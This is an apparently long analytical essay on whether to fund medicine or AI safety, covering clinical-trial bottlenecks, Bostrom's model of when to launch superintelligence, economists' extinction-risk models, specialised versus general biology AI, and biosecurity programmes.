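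Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that clinical trials could take one year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that a trial's length depends little on how confident anyone is in the drug. Researchers still have to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at 10 sites, satisfy unclear regulations and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states.

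This is right about confidence, but a drug that works much better does need a smaller trial. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so if a drug works twice as well, a trial that needed 1,000 patients needs only about 250. Trefethen made a similar point about drugs whose side effects show up quickly. Researchers could use a small trial to show that such a drug works, then check its safety in thousands of people without following them for years.

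The other obstacles on Asimov Press's list could also be reduced. Capable AI could find suitable patients, prepare the paperwork and organise the shipping, and governments could change the regulations. That would probably save a lot of time, but it requires cooperation from hospitals and regulators as well as better software.

Building factories and clinics depends mostly on wealth. *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argues that the biggest barrier to medical progress is a world economy too small to support transformative new treatments (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Trefethen partly agrees, since he thinks complicated treatments will reach most people only if economies grow. If advanced AI brings that growth, it will help pay for the factories, clinics and staff that he considers necessary. This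 is a serious problem for his argument, because some bottlenecks may become easier to remove later, even though intelligence alone would not remove them.

AI can do much less about how long the body takes to change. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* says much of the data scientists need about cancer does not exist yet and has to grow "at the pace of natural aging". For example, researchers who want to know what happens in the blood ten years before Alzheimer's symptoms appear need samples from people who are still healthy, and must then wait to see who becomes ill. If they start in 2026, they will have ten years of results in 2036. An advanced AI that arrives in 2031 could analyse the samples far better than anyone can now, but it could not go back and collect them if nobody had. The case for spending before advanced AI arrives is strongest for this kind of slow data collection,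 provided that no catastrophe comes first.

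## The case for reaching advanced AI sooner to save lives

The arguments so far are about what to fund before advanced AI arrives, assuming a fixed arrival date. A third view is that the date itself matters most for people's health. If advanced AI will cure most diseases, people it could have saved will die during every year of delay, and even a delay that makes AI safer may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

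Optimists start from a forecast like Dario Amodei's. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If such AI arrived in 2030, treatments that researchers would otherwise have found in 2080 might exist by 2035. If it arrived in 2040, patients would have to wait until 2045, and many who died in between would have lived had it arrived in 2030.

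*The costs of caution*, published in Planned Obsolescence, is an early statement of the argument. It was a reply to someone who had asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of the terminally ill. The writer had grandparents in their nineties and thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years, but still wanted to slow down because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. People can therefore agree that a delay would lead to deaths and still disagree about whether to delay. The answer depends on how big the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

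### How much risk would be worth taking?

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, still takes that danger seriously. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. In practice, he counts the people alive today. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short, and he does not count the loss of all later generations.

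People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom assumes that if advanced AI goes well, it will lead to treatments that reverse ageing, so that everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about one in 1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Now suppose that launching the AI carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once. Life expectancy after launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as

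*x* < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

If AI raises people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can reverse ageing, and much less on whether it can cure particular diseases.

Slow delivery of the treatments weakens the argument only slightly. If they took ten years after launch to reach people, about 22% of those alive at launch would die before getting them, but the limit would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%. Trefethen's bottlenecks would seriously weaken the argument only if they permanently kept the treatments from most people.

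These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, but people could also wait to launch until AI is safer.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let *p* be the risk if someone launched today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400). The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

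*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. A yearly reduction of 10% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105.

In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die who might have lived to benefit. Under the formula, waiting is worthwhile only while research lowers the risk by enough to make up for these deaths. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes two percentage points. The deaths in that year cause about the same loss, since 2.5% of people lose an 80% chance of a very long life. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only about eight months.

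A higher starting risk usually justifies a longer wait before launching advanced AI, but faster safety research can lengthen or shorten it. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch immediately if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, because waiting would achieve so little. They should wait 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year, because the work is soon done.

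Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life the further off they are. This makes the distant centuries worth less and so favours a longer wait. The second is that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which favours a shorter wait. The third is risk aversion. Few people would stake their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years, so Bostrom makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before. The table shows what his formulas give when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, with each row adding to the one above.

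| What the calculation includes | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These waits are short compared with the indefinite moratorium that some safety campaigners want, and they leave a lot of danger at launch. In the bottom right case, people launch after 8.4 years with about a 21% chance that the AI kills everyone.

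People's interests also conflict in ways the averages don't show. With a starting risk of 50% and only years of life counted, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live, and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, should therefore favour an earlier date than these averages suggest.

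Bostrom's practical advice is to build advanced AI quickly, then pause briefly before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system. He does not go as far as recommending a policy. Nobody controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

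### Medicine could buy time for safety

The reasoning so far assumes that the death rate stays the same until launch. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower it quickly. Most deaths come from ageing and other medical causes, and new treatments would face the slow trials and delivery that Trefethen describes. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, for example if AI helps someone make a biological weapon or makes a major war more likely. A higher death rate before launch would be a reason to launch sooner.

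An effective treatment for ageing would instead favour waiting longer. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without advanced AI. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting nine and a half years does now, since the first five years would pass at today's death rate and the other 45 at a tenth of it. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk had become minimal. The treatment would not have to exist yet, because once people could see it coming, most of them could expect to live through the wait.

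Less dramatic progress would also help. If the death rate halved, so that people had 80 years left on average, the eight-month wait in the table would become 6.6 years. The effect is smaller if people discount the future and expect life to be twice as good after launch, with the wait rising from 6.7 to 9.5 years.

So medical progress could give safety researchers more time, which is a reason for people who put safety first to care about medicine. But it is a reason to fund only some kinds of medicine. A new Alzheimer's drug would help patients greatly, but it would not come close to halving the death rate. The extra time also helps only if AI developers use it, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to postpone a launch because people are living longer.

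When Bostrom posted the paper online, one commenter complained that he had treated the chance of ordinary biotechnology greatly extending life as a side case. The paper has eight scenarios for the speed of safety research but gives no probability that such biotechnology will arrive in the next 20 to 40 years. Others suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but said that research on ageing had been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

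The same model also gives a strong reason to pay for safety research. Each percentage point cut from the risk adds 14 years (1% of 1,400) to the life expectancy of everyone alive. If the risk at launch is 20%, launching a year earlier adds about 27 years, about as much as cutting the risk by two percentage points. Companies already spend enormous sums on reaching advanced AI sooner, so a donor could add very little. Even someone who wants AI as soon as possible might therefore do more good by funding safety research, as long as the work does not cause much delay.

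### Why economists allow less risk

Other people have built similar models and reached very different limits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but also has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and asks how long people should keep it running.

The answer depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. This is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises people's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them, so they should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

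That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money stops adding to well-being. Jones first assumes that every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility). People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. He then assumes, more cautiously, that well-being has an upper limit and that the average American already has six-sevenths of it. In that case, people would accept a 4% risk and stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not run the AI at all under either assumption, because the multiple is already above five.

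The acceptable risk is higher if AI also reduces the death rate, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does for someone who is already rich. In an article by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones explains that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". Life expectancy in this model would rise from 100 years to 200. If people valued all years equally, Bostrom's first formula would put the limit at 50%, but people in Jones's model value later years less.

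Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, points out that in Jones's simplest model people get no richer when the AI is off. If Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, people choose to run the AI for less time, especially with logarithmic utility. The correction is fair because the world would still make some progress without advanced AI, in medicine as well as in income.

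The strictest limit on acceptable extinction risk comes from Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity if AI raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might cause immediate extinction. In their baseline, with a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%. With logarithmic utility and all else equal, the planner accepts up to 45%.

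Such a large jump shows how much the result depends on the value of extra money. In the baseline, well-being has an upper limit. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results fit a starting point at which people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the maximum well-being, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. If people instead start at 16 times subsistence, which matches Jones's figure, the same calculation allows a risk of about 16%. The conclusion that no sensible planner would risk even 1% is therefore much less robust than it looks.

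Growiec and Prettner differ from Bostrom most in which benefits of AI they count. They count only higher consumption, while Bostrom counts mainly longer lives, which he assumes will be 35 times longer. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but Growiec and Prettner's is more relevant to someone who thinks AI will make people rich and that they will still die at 80.

Discounting also explains some of the gap. Bostrom's 97% limit is calculated without discounting, so a year of life in the 33rd century counts as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit then falls to 44%, even if AI still ends ageing as assumed.

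The models also differ in whose loss from extinction they count. In Bostrom's, each person loses about 40 years of life, while in Growiec and Prettner's, a planner loses humanity's entire future. But discounted at 3% a year, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth only about 33 years at that level, so counting the entire future matters less in their model than one might expect.

### Objections to adding up years of life

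In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responds with dismay to Bostrom's paper, though he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI. He objects first that most people do not want what the model assumes they want. He expects that if you asked people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. He regards the reply that people are confused about their own interests as paternalism that risks killing everyone.

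Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go a bit too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. This is a good reply to the surgery comparison, because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom's own figures show that many people would prefer a different launch date, and some might oppose a launch altogether.

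Several commenters on the paper made the related point that people care about more than their own years of life. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives. An old person may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but a young person may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This argument covers relatives who are alive now but not the wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom accepted needs a separate analysis.

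Another commenter found a problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. By the first formula this is an improvement, though almost everyone would call it an atrocity. The average also differs from what most individuals get if the treatments reach only the rich. If a tenth of people get them, the average is 176 years and the formula allows a risk of 77%, even though the other nine-tenths would face that risk without living any longer than before.

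In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some commenters worried about AI that lets a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever, or that keeps people alive in terrible conditions. Technology that could keep someone healthy for 1,400 years could presumably also keep them suffering for that long. Bostrom's quality-of-life weights are always positive, so his calculations leave out fates worse than death. Even a small chance of such a future could justify a much longer wait.

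The angriest objection was to the person-affecting view. One commenter compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone who stood in the way of a goal, and said that choosing it determined the answer before any calculation. Bostrom replied that the view has a long history in philosophy and does not represent his complete opinion. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, like one party in a parliament, and that it is useful to know how each party would vote. He added that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations, so the view is closer to ordinary politics than its critics admit.

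He is right about government spending. But people can prefer to spend money on the living without being indifferent to extinction, as the commenter pointed out, and very few people are indifferent to it. Häggström suspects that people will quote the paper as a case for speed despite its disclaimers, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. Bostrom had planned to include the interests of future people, but set them aside because the paper was getting too long, and said he might never finish that part.

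### Counting future people

Bostrom had considered both views more than 20 years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

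Bostrom concluded that, despite the losses from delay, someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first, almost regardless of how long it takes. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. If humanity could use the galaxies' resources for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

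In the same paper, he noted that this does not follow on a person-affecting view. Future generations can wait for a safer launch, but people alive now will die of old age. Someone who cares only about people alive now has to weigh the danger of launching too early against the deaths during a delay. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff, so it is less of a reversal than it seemed to some readers.

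In the timing formula, someone who cares about the whole of humanity's future would replace the yearly death rate of individuals with the yearly risk that humanity dies out from a cause other than AI. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, and that AI's risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, as before. The best wait is then about 29 years instead of eight months, and AI's risk at launch is below 1%. But about half of the people alive at the start would die during those 29 years, and some of them would have lived for centuries if the launch had come sooner and gone well.

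The result holds only if future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving a life in 500 years is worth less than one two-millionth as much as saving one today. Many philosophers think a life should not count for less just because it comes later. Bostrom's 2003 argument still holds with some discounting, but over millions of years the rate would have to be far below 3% a year.

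In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who discounts the future less sometimes accepts a higher risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk rises from 45% to 88% when the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. This happens because the planner must choose between risky AI now and no such AI ever, and a patient planner places more value on centuries of rapid growth. If the planner could also wait, patience would normally be a reason to delay until AI was safer.

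Most people care about future generations as well as people alive now. One commenter on the 2026 paper tested what happens if people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Even this fairly modest concern for future people therefore leads to a long delay, during which about a quarter of the people alive today would die.

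## The case for medical AI without a race to general AI

The case for speed assumes that advanced AI is the best route to new cures. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) disputes this. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. She thinks that biology, missing data and broken institutions hold back cancer treatment more than a lack of intelligence does, so specialised AI tools and better trials would help patients more than superintelligence would.

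*Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, rejects as a "false choice" the idea that people must accept a risk of extinction to get cancer cures. If that is right, medicine and safety do not have to compete, because the race to superintelligence draws money away from medicine and creates the danger that safety research has to deal with.

### What holds back cancer treatment

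Javorsky's father died of oesophageal cancer. When doctors diagnosed him, the five-year survival rate was about 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%. Scientists learned a great deal about biology in that time, so she concludes that more knowledge does not automatically bring better treatments.

Like Trefethen, Javorsky puts much of the blame on missing data. A computer can work from complete rules in chess or mathematics, but nobody has such rules for how a human body responds to a drug, and researchers have measured far too little. The United States has no national collection that links the genetics of tumours to scans, treatments and results. She adds that hospitals' electronic records are designed for billing.

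Cancer is also many diseases. Cells within a single tumour can carry different mutations, and a drug that works very well for 30% of patients may fail its trial because the average result is poor. More than 90% of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in people.

People who expect AI to speed everything up often point to the COVID vaccines. Javorsky replies that COVID symptoms appear within 7 to 10 days of exposure, so researchers could quickly see whether a vaccine worked, and that they had already spent a decade on the underlying technology. Most cancer trials, by contrast, need to follow patients for five or six years. The last obstacle she describes is money. Researchers used AI to discover an antibiotic called halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it because the market for new antibiotics is weak, as Trefethen described.

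Some of her evidence is shaky. She says that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, but the Center for Humane Technology notes in its corrections that the paper behind this figure gives no method for it. The Center also corrects her claim that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, since doctors can cure hepatitis C and some leukaemias. She describes cancer mortality as largely flat, although the US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s. Even if many new papers had produced no cures, that would be little evidence of what a much more capable AI could do.

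Her practical proposals do not depend on these claims. *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies the essay, calls for more money for AI tools that detect cancer early, predict whether a drug will be toxic, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. It also calls for a national cancer database, trials that test several drugs at once, and a nonprofit to take unprofitable drugs through approval. Cheaper manufacturing could cut the price of CAR-T, a treatment made from immune cells, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000.

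The roadmap gives most weight to finding biomarkers that reliably show early whether a treatment is working. These could shorten trials from decades to years, but researchers would first have to follow at least one full course of the disease to check the biomarkers' reliability. Much of this work is not AI, and a funder who agreed with Javorsky would spend heavily on inputs that complement AI.

### Could the $540 billion have gone to medicine?

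Javorsky compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she says private markets will spend in 2026 on building superintelligence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she says society invests too much in computing and too little in measuring biology. Tristan Harris, who interviewed her for the podcast, suggested redirecting a third of the $540 billion, which would be $180 billion, or 25 times the institute's budget.

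The comparison gives a good sense of scale, but no one can redirect the money. The institute spends taxes, while the $540 billion comes from companies and investors who expect a profit. If they lost faith in AI, they would look for profit elsewhere, and Javorsky's own example of antibiotics shows that much of the medicine patients need is unprofitable. Some of the money also pays for data centres that run today's AI products, including those that medical researchers use.

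AI and medicine compete directly for venture capital, because an investor who backs an AI laboratory cannot put the same dollars into a cancer start-up. Javorsky says that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but AI may not have caused the fall, since investors have other reasons to avoid biotech. Governments could move money more reliably through taxation. A 2% levy on $540 billion would raise $10.8 billion, more than the National Cancer Institute's budget, but only a legislature can impose one.

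The safety-first commenter under Mowshowitz's post could accept much of this. The commenter conceded that health spending would be more attractive if the laboratories moved resources from the race to general AI into both alignment and medicine. So people who disagree about whether alignment or medicine should come first can still agree that the race is the best source of money.

However, this option is open only to those with some control over the race, such as governments, investors and the laboratories. The small foundation with $1 million still has to choose between eye screening and safety tests. The OpenAI Foundation is in between, because it can turn part of its stake in OpenAI into money for other things. Its $25 billion pledge equals about three and a half years of the National Cancer Institute's budget, but health and safety then compete for that money too.

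### Differential technology development

The more general idea of differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, supports Javorsky's position. It means speeding up protective or safe technologies relative to dangerous ones. It starts from the observation that people can rarely stop a technology for good but can often change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, an engineered virus would be much less dangerous if factories could already produce a vaccine against any new virus within weeks.

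A government can change the order by slowing the dangerous technology, a donor can do so by paying for the protection, or someone can develop a safer substitute that gives people most of what they wanted from the dangerous technology. Javorsky's plan relies mainly on substitution. If specialised tools can deliver the medical benefits, companies can no longer use those benefits to justify a race to superintelligence.

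Specialised medical AI reduces the danger from general AI only if it reduces demand for general AI. Companies are also building general AI to write software and automate office work, and a good cancer tool would not change that. It might even encourage the companies. Javorsky complains that they already cite the successes of small, specialised models as evidence of what superintelligence will do.

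The principle also supports some kinds of spending more than others. Alignment research and defences against pandemics protect people directly, whereas software that reads mammograms is merely harmless. A funder who followed differential technology development would usually put safety research ahead of most cancer tools, unless the tools actually weakened support for the race to general AI.

### How much do better algorithms matter?

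Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay. In *F Cancer*, he shares her objection to the fantasy that the right algorithm would immediately solve cancer. He repeats her example of tanespimycin, a drug in which further investment was hard to justify because it was difficult to produce and its patent was close to expiring. But he thinks she underrates how important the right algorithm is and how far away it remains.

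Marcus quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who found AI models "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry problems and said this was because they learn from human language. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) also reports these remarks. Marcus concludes that beating cancer will take both reform and deeper forms of AI that reason better about biology, and that "the sooner we get there the better". If he is right, today's tools are not enough and someone has to keep developing more capable AI, though it might not have to be general. In the near term, Marcus expects most of the benefit to come from giving people better tools, which is close to what Javorsky wants.

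In *Must AI cure cancer?*, from the newsletter fasterplease, James Pethokoukis argues that AI does not have to cure cancer to be worth celebrating. The cost of developing a new medicine has doubled about every nine years, and he says reversing that trend would be a great achievement. He cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI. It puts their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with about 6% historically, and estimates that AI could cut development costs by 25% to 30%.

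The 10% was presumably projected from how candidates did at each stage of testing, since Transformer notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. Most of the improvement is in the early trials. If the improvement holds up, Javorsky is wrong that intelligence is not the bottleneck, because choosing the right molecule was evidently part of the problem. But it came from machine-learning systems that help scientists design and choose molecules, which are among the tools she wants to fund.

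### Do specialised models still lead in biology?

Ricks made his remark in March 2026, and general models have since improved a lot. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave four general models only the amino acid sequences of proteins and asked about each protein's parts and function. Claude Fable 5.2 identified at least one correct component in 39 of 45 proteins, compared with 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

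Mungall and Joachimiak also tested whether the models were actually using the sequence. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 enzymes as active after a change to a single amino acid that the enzyme needs to work, but classified all 58 as active when the same kind of change was made at a point with no known function. In one case, three of the models gave a different answer from a standard database about which amino acid is responsible for an enzyme's activity, and further evidence strongly favoured the models. However, the models were just as confident when they were wrong, and Mungall and Joachimiak did not run specialised tools on the same tasks.

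Two evaluations compared general AI models directly with specialised protein models. Tu and Chen found that Fable 5.2 and another Claude model could predict the next amino acid in a protein about as well as dedicated protein models. The PG-LLM benchmark tested how well 13 general models could rank variants of a protein in 276 tasks. The best general model beat most specialised models that also work from the sequence alone, but the leading specialised model still did better.

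*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) claims a clearer win for a very large general model. On predicting what enzymes do, the model scored 72.7, while Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same underlying data, scored 19.8. The paper attributes the gap to the general model's size and reasoning ability, but that model was also trained on a version of the data rewritten in more fluent language. Biology-Instruction was also a weak baseline, scoring only 2.6 on another of the tasks.

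Other work gives less reason to expect scale to solve biology. *GenomeQA* (2026), a test of general models on raw DNA, reports that they still have clear limits. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, finds that larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones, and suggests that new kinds of data may help more than size. This supports Javorsky's emphasis on measurement. But specialisation does not guarantee quality either. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 language models on 26 tasks. The general model DeepSeek-V3.1 came second, while NatureLM, which was built for science, was below average.

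General and specialised models may also merge. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects a general language model to a specialised component that predicts protein shapes. The combined model can do both jobs, though the protein training cut its score on a general test from 77.4% to 70.3%.

Specialised models therefore still seem to lead on at least some well-defined tasks, but by much less than Javorsky's argument implies. She could still be right, because the general models in these comparisons already exist, and doctors and scientists could keep using them if the race stopped. The jump from 7 proteins to 39 between two generations of Claude is harder for her to explain. If the next generation improves as much, stopping the race would deprive medicine of some benefit.

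### Biology models can also add risk

Javorsky says that specialised tools do not carry the systemic risks of superintelligence. This is true of software that reads mammograms, but less true of models that help scientists understand and design biological molecules, because someone could use the same abilities to cause an outbreak. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) warns that increasingly capable AI creates new biological risks and could make harmful activity easier. Some medical AI can therefore increase the chance of a catastrophe, and a funder should count that risk against it.

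Companies have responded partly by controlling who can use their models. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, in April 2026, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Although the model is specialised, at least in its purpose, OpenAI still relies on vetting and other controls on access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which OpenAI sponsors access for trusted developers working on defences such as early detection of outbreaks. OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration", much the same idea as differential technology development.

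Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have a similar programme. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the programme aims to prevent misuse of DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists deal with outbreaks. Governments can also test models for dangerous abilities. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the US government's testing centre to decide first which outcomes matter most, then look for the abilities that could lead to them.

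The UK has gone further and is setting up an organisation for this purpose. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will also work with the medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed drugs.

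Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are contributing computing credits, model access and technical support rather than cash. According to Javorsky, computing is not what medicine lacks most. The government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years the £100 million would cover, so it is too early to judge what the lab will achieve.

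The lab is still a good example of spending that serves both causes, because making vaccines faster would help ordinary patients and protect people from an engineered pandemic. But it will depend on models from two of the companies leading the race that Javorsky wants to avoid, and like other bio-resilience work, it is not alignment research. Stan reports that the same package, worth more than £600 million, includes a separate £120 million for the AI Security Institute, so ministers still had to decide how much to give the lab and how much to give the institute.

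## Would waiting make medical AI cheaper?

The safety-first argument relies partly on the idea that later AI will do today's medical work much better and more cheaply. If it does, patients lose little when medicine comes second. Computer buyers face a similar choice between acting now and waiting. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), written partly as a joke by five astronomers at the University of Arizona, works out whether a researcher with a long calculation should buy a computer now or wait and buy a better one later. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.

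The researcher in their model has a fixed budget, buys one machine and keeps it until the calculation ends. Suppose the calculation would take *N* months on today's machine. After waiting *s* months, the researcher can buy a machine that is 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, and so finishes after a total of

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

A longer wait increases the first term and shrinks the second. A calculation that would take more than 18/ln 2 months today, or about 26 months, finishes sooner if the researcher waits the right amount of time for a faster machine. Shorter calculations finish earliest if the researcher starts immediately. For a calculation that would take 41.2 months today, the best wait is a year. The new machine then needs 26 months, so the result arrives about three months earlier than if the researcher had started immediately.

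Chips now improve slightly more slowly than this. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which raises the threshold to about 30 months. The gains have also been uneven. Buyers who waited from early 2023 to mid-2024 gained almost nothing, while those who waited for the next generation of chips got roughly twice the performance.

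AI companies face the same choice when they train a model, because a long training run misses any improvements that arrive after it starts. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that better chips add another 35%, for a fourfold gain in all. The astronomers' formula then gives a threshold of 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's own estimate. But Epoch also thinks companies can add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort. Waiting has less advantage if the tools can improve after the work starts, which matters a lot for medical research.

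### Starting now with tools that improve

As an illustration, suppose a research project would take *R* years at today's speed, and that better AI doubles the speed of research every *d* years. If the team has to choose its tools at the start and keep them, the astronomers' formula gives a best wait of

*d* × log₂(*R* × ln 2 / *d*).

If *R* is five years and *d* is one year, the team should wait 1.8 years and then work for 1.4 years, finishing after 3.2 years instead of five. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that AI doubles the speed of medical research every year.

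Few research teams have to keep the same tools for five years, though. Most could start with today's AI and switch whenever a better model comes out, so that their speed doubles each year while they work. A team that starts now then finishes after

*d* × log₂(1 + *R* × ln 2 / *d*)

years, or 2.2 years in this example. That is about 13 months earlier than the team that waited for better tools and then kept them. But the funder pays for 2.2 years of work instead of 1.4, about 50% more. Waiting now saves money and loses time.

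A team that waits can also upgrade its tools after it starts. If it waits one year, it finishes after 2.5 years, and the funder again pays for only about 1.5 years of work. Waiting delays the result by three and a half months, because the team skips the year when its tools would have been slowest. The table compares the four plans, and its last column adds eight years of clinical trials, which AI does not shorten in this example.

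| Plan | Years of research to pay for | Research ends after | Trials end after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep the same tools | 5.0 | 5.0 years | 13.0 years |
| Wait 1.8 years, then keep the same tools | 1.4 | 3.2 years | 11.2 years |
| Start now, upgrade along the way | 2.2 | 2.2 years | 10.2 years |
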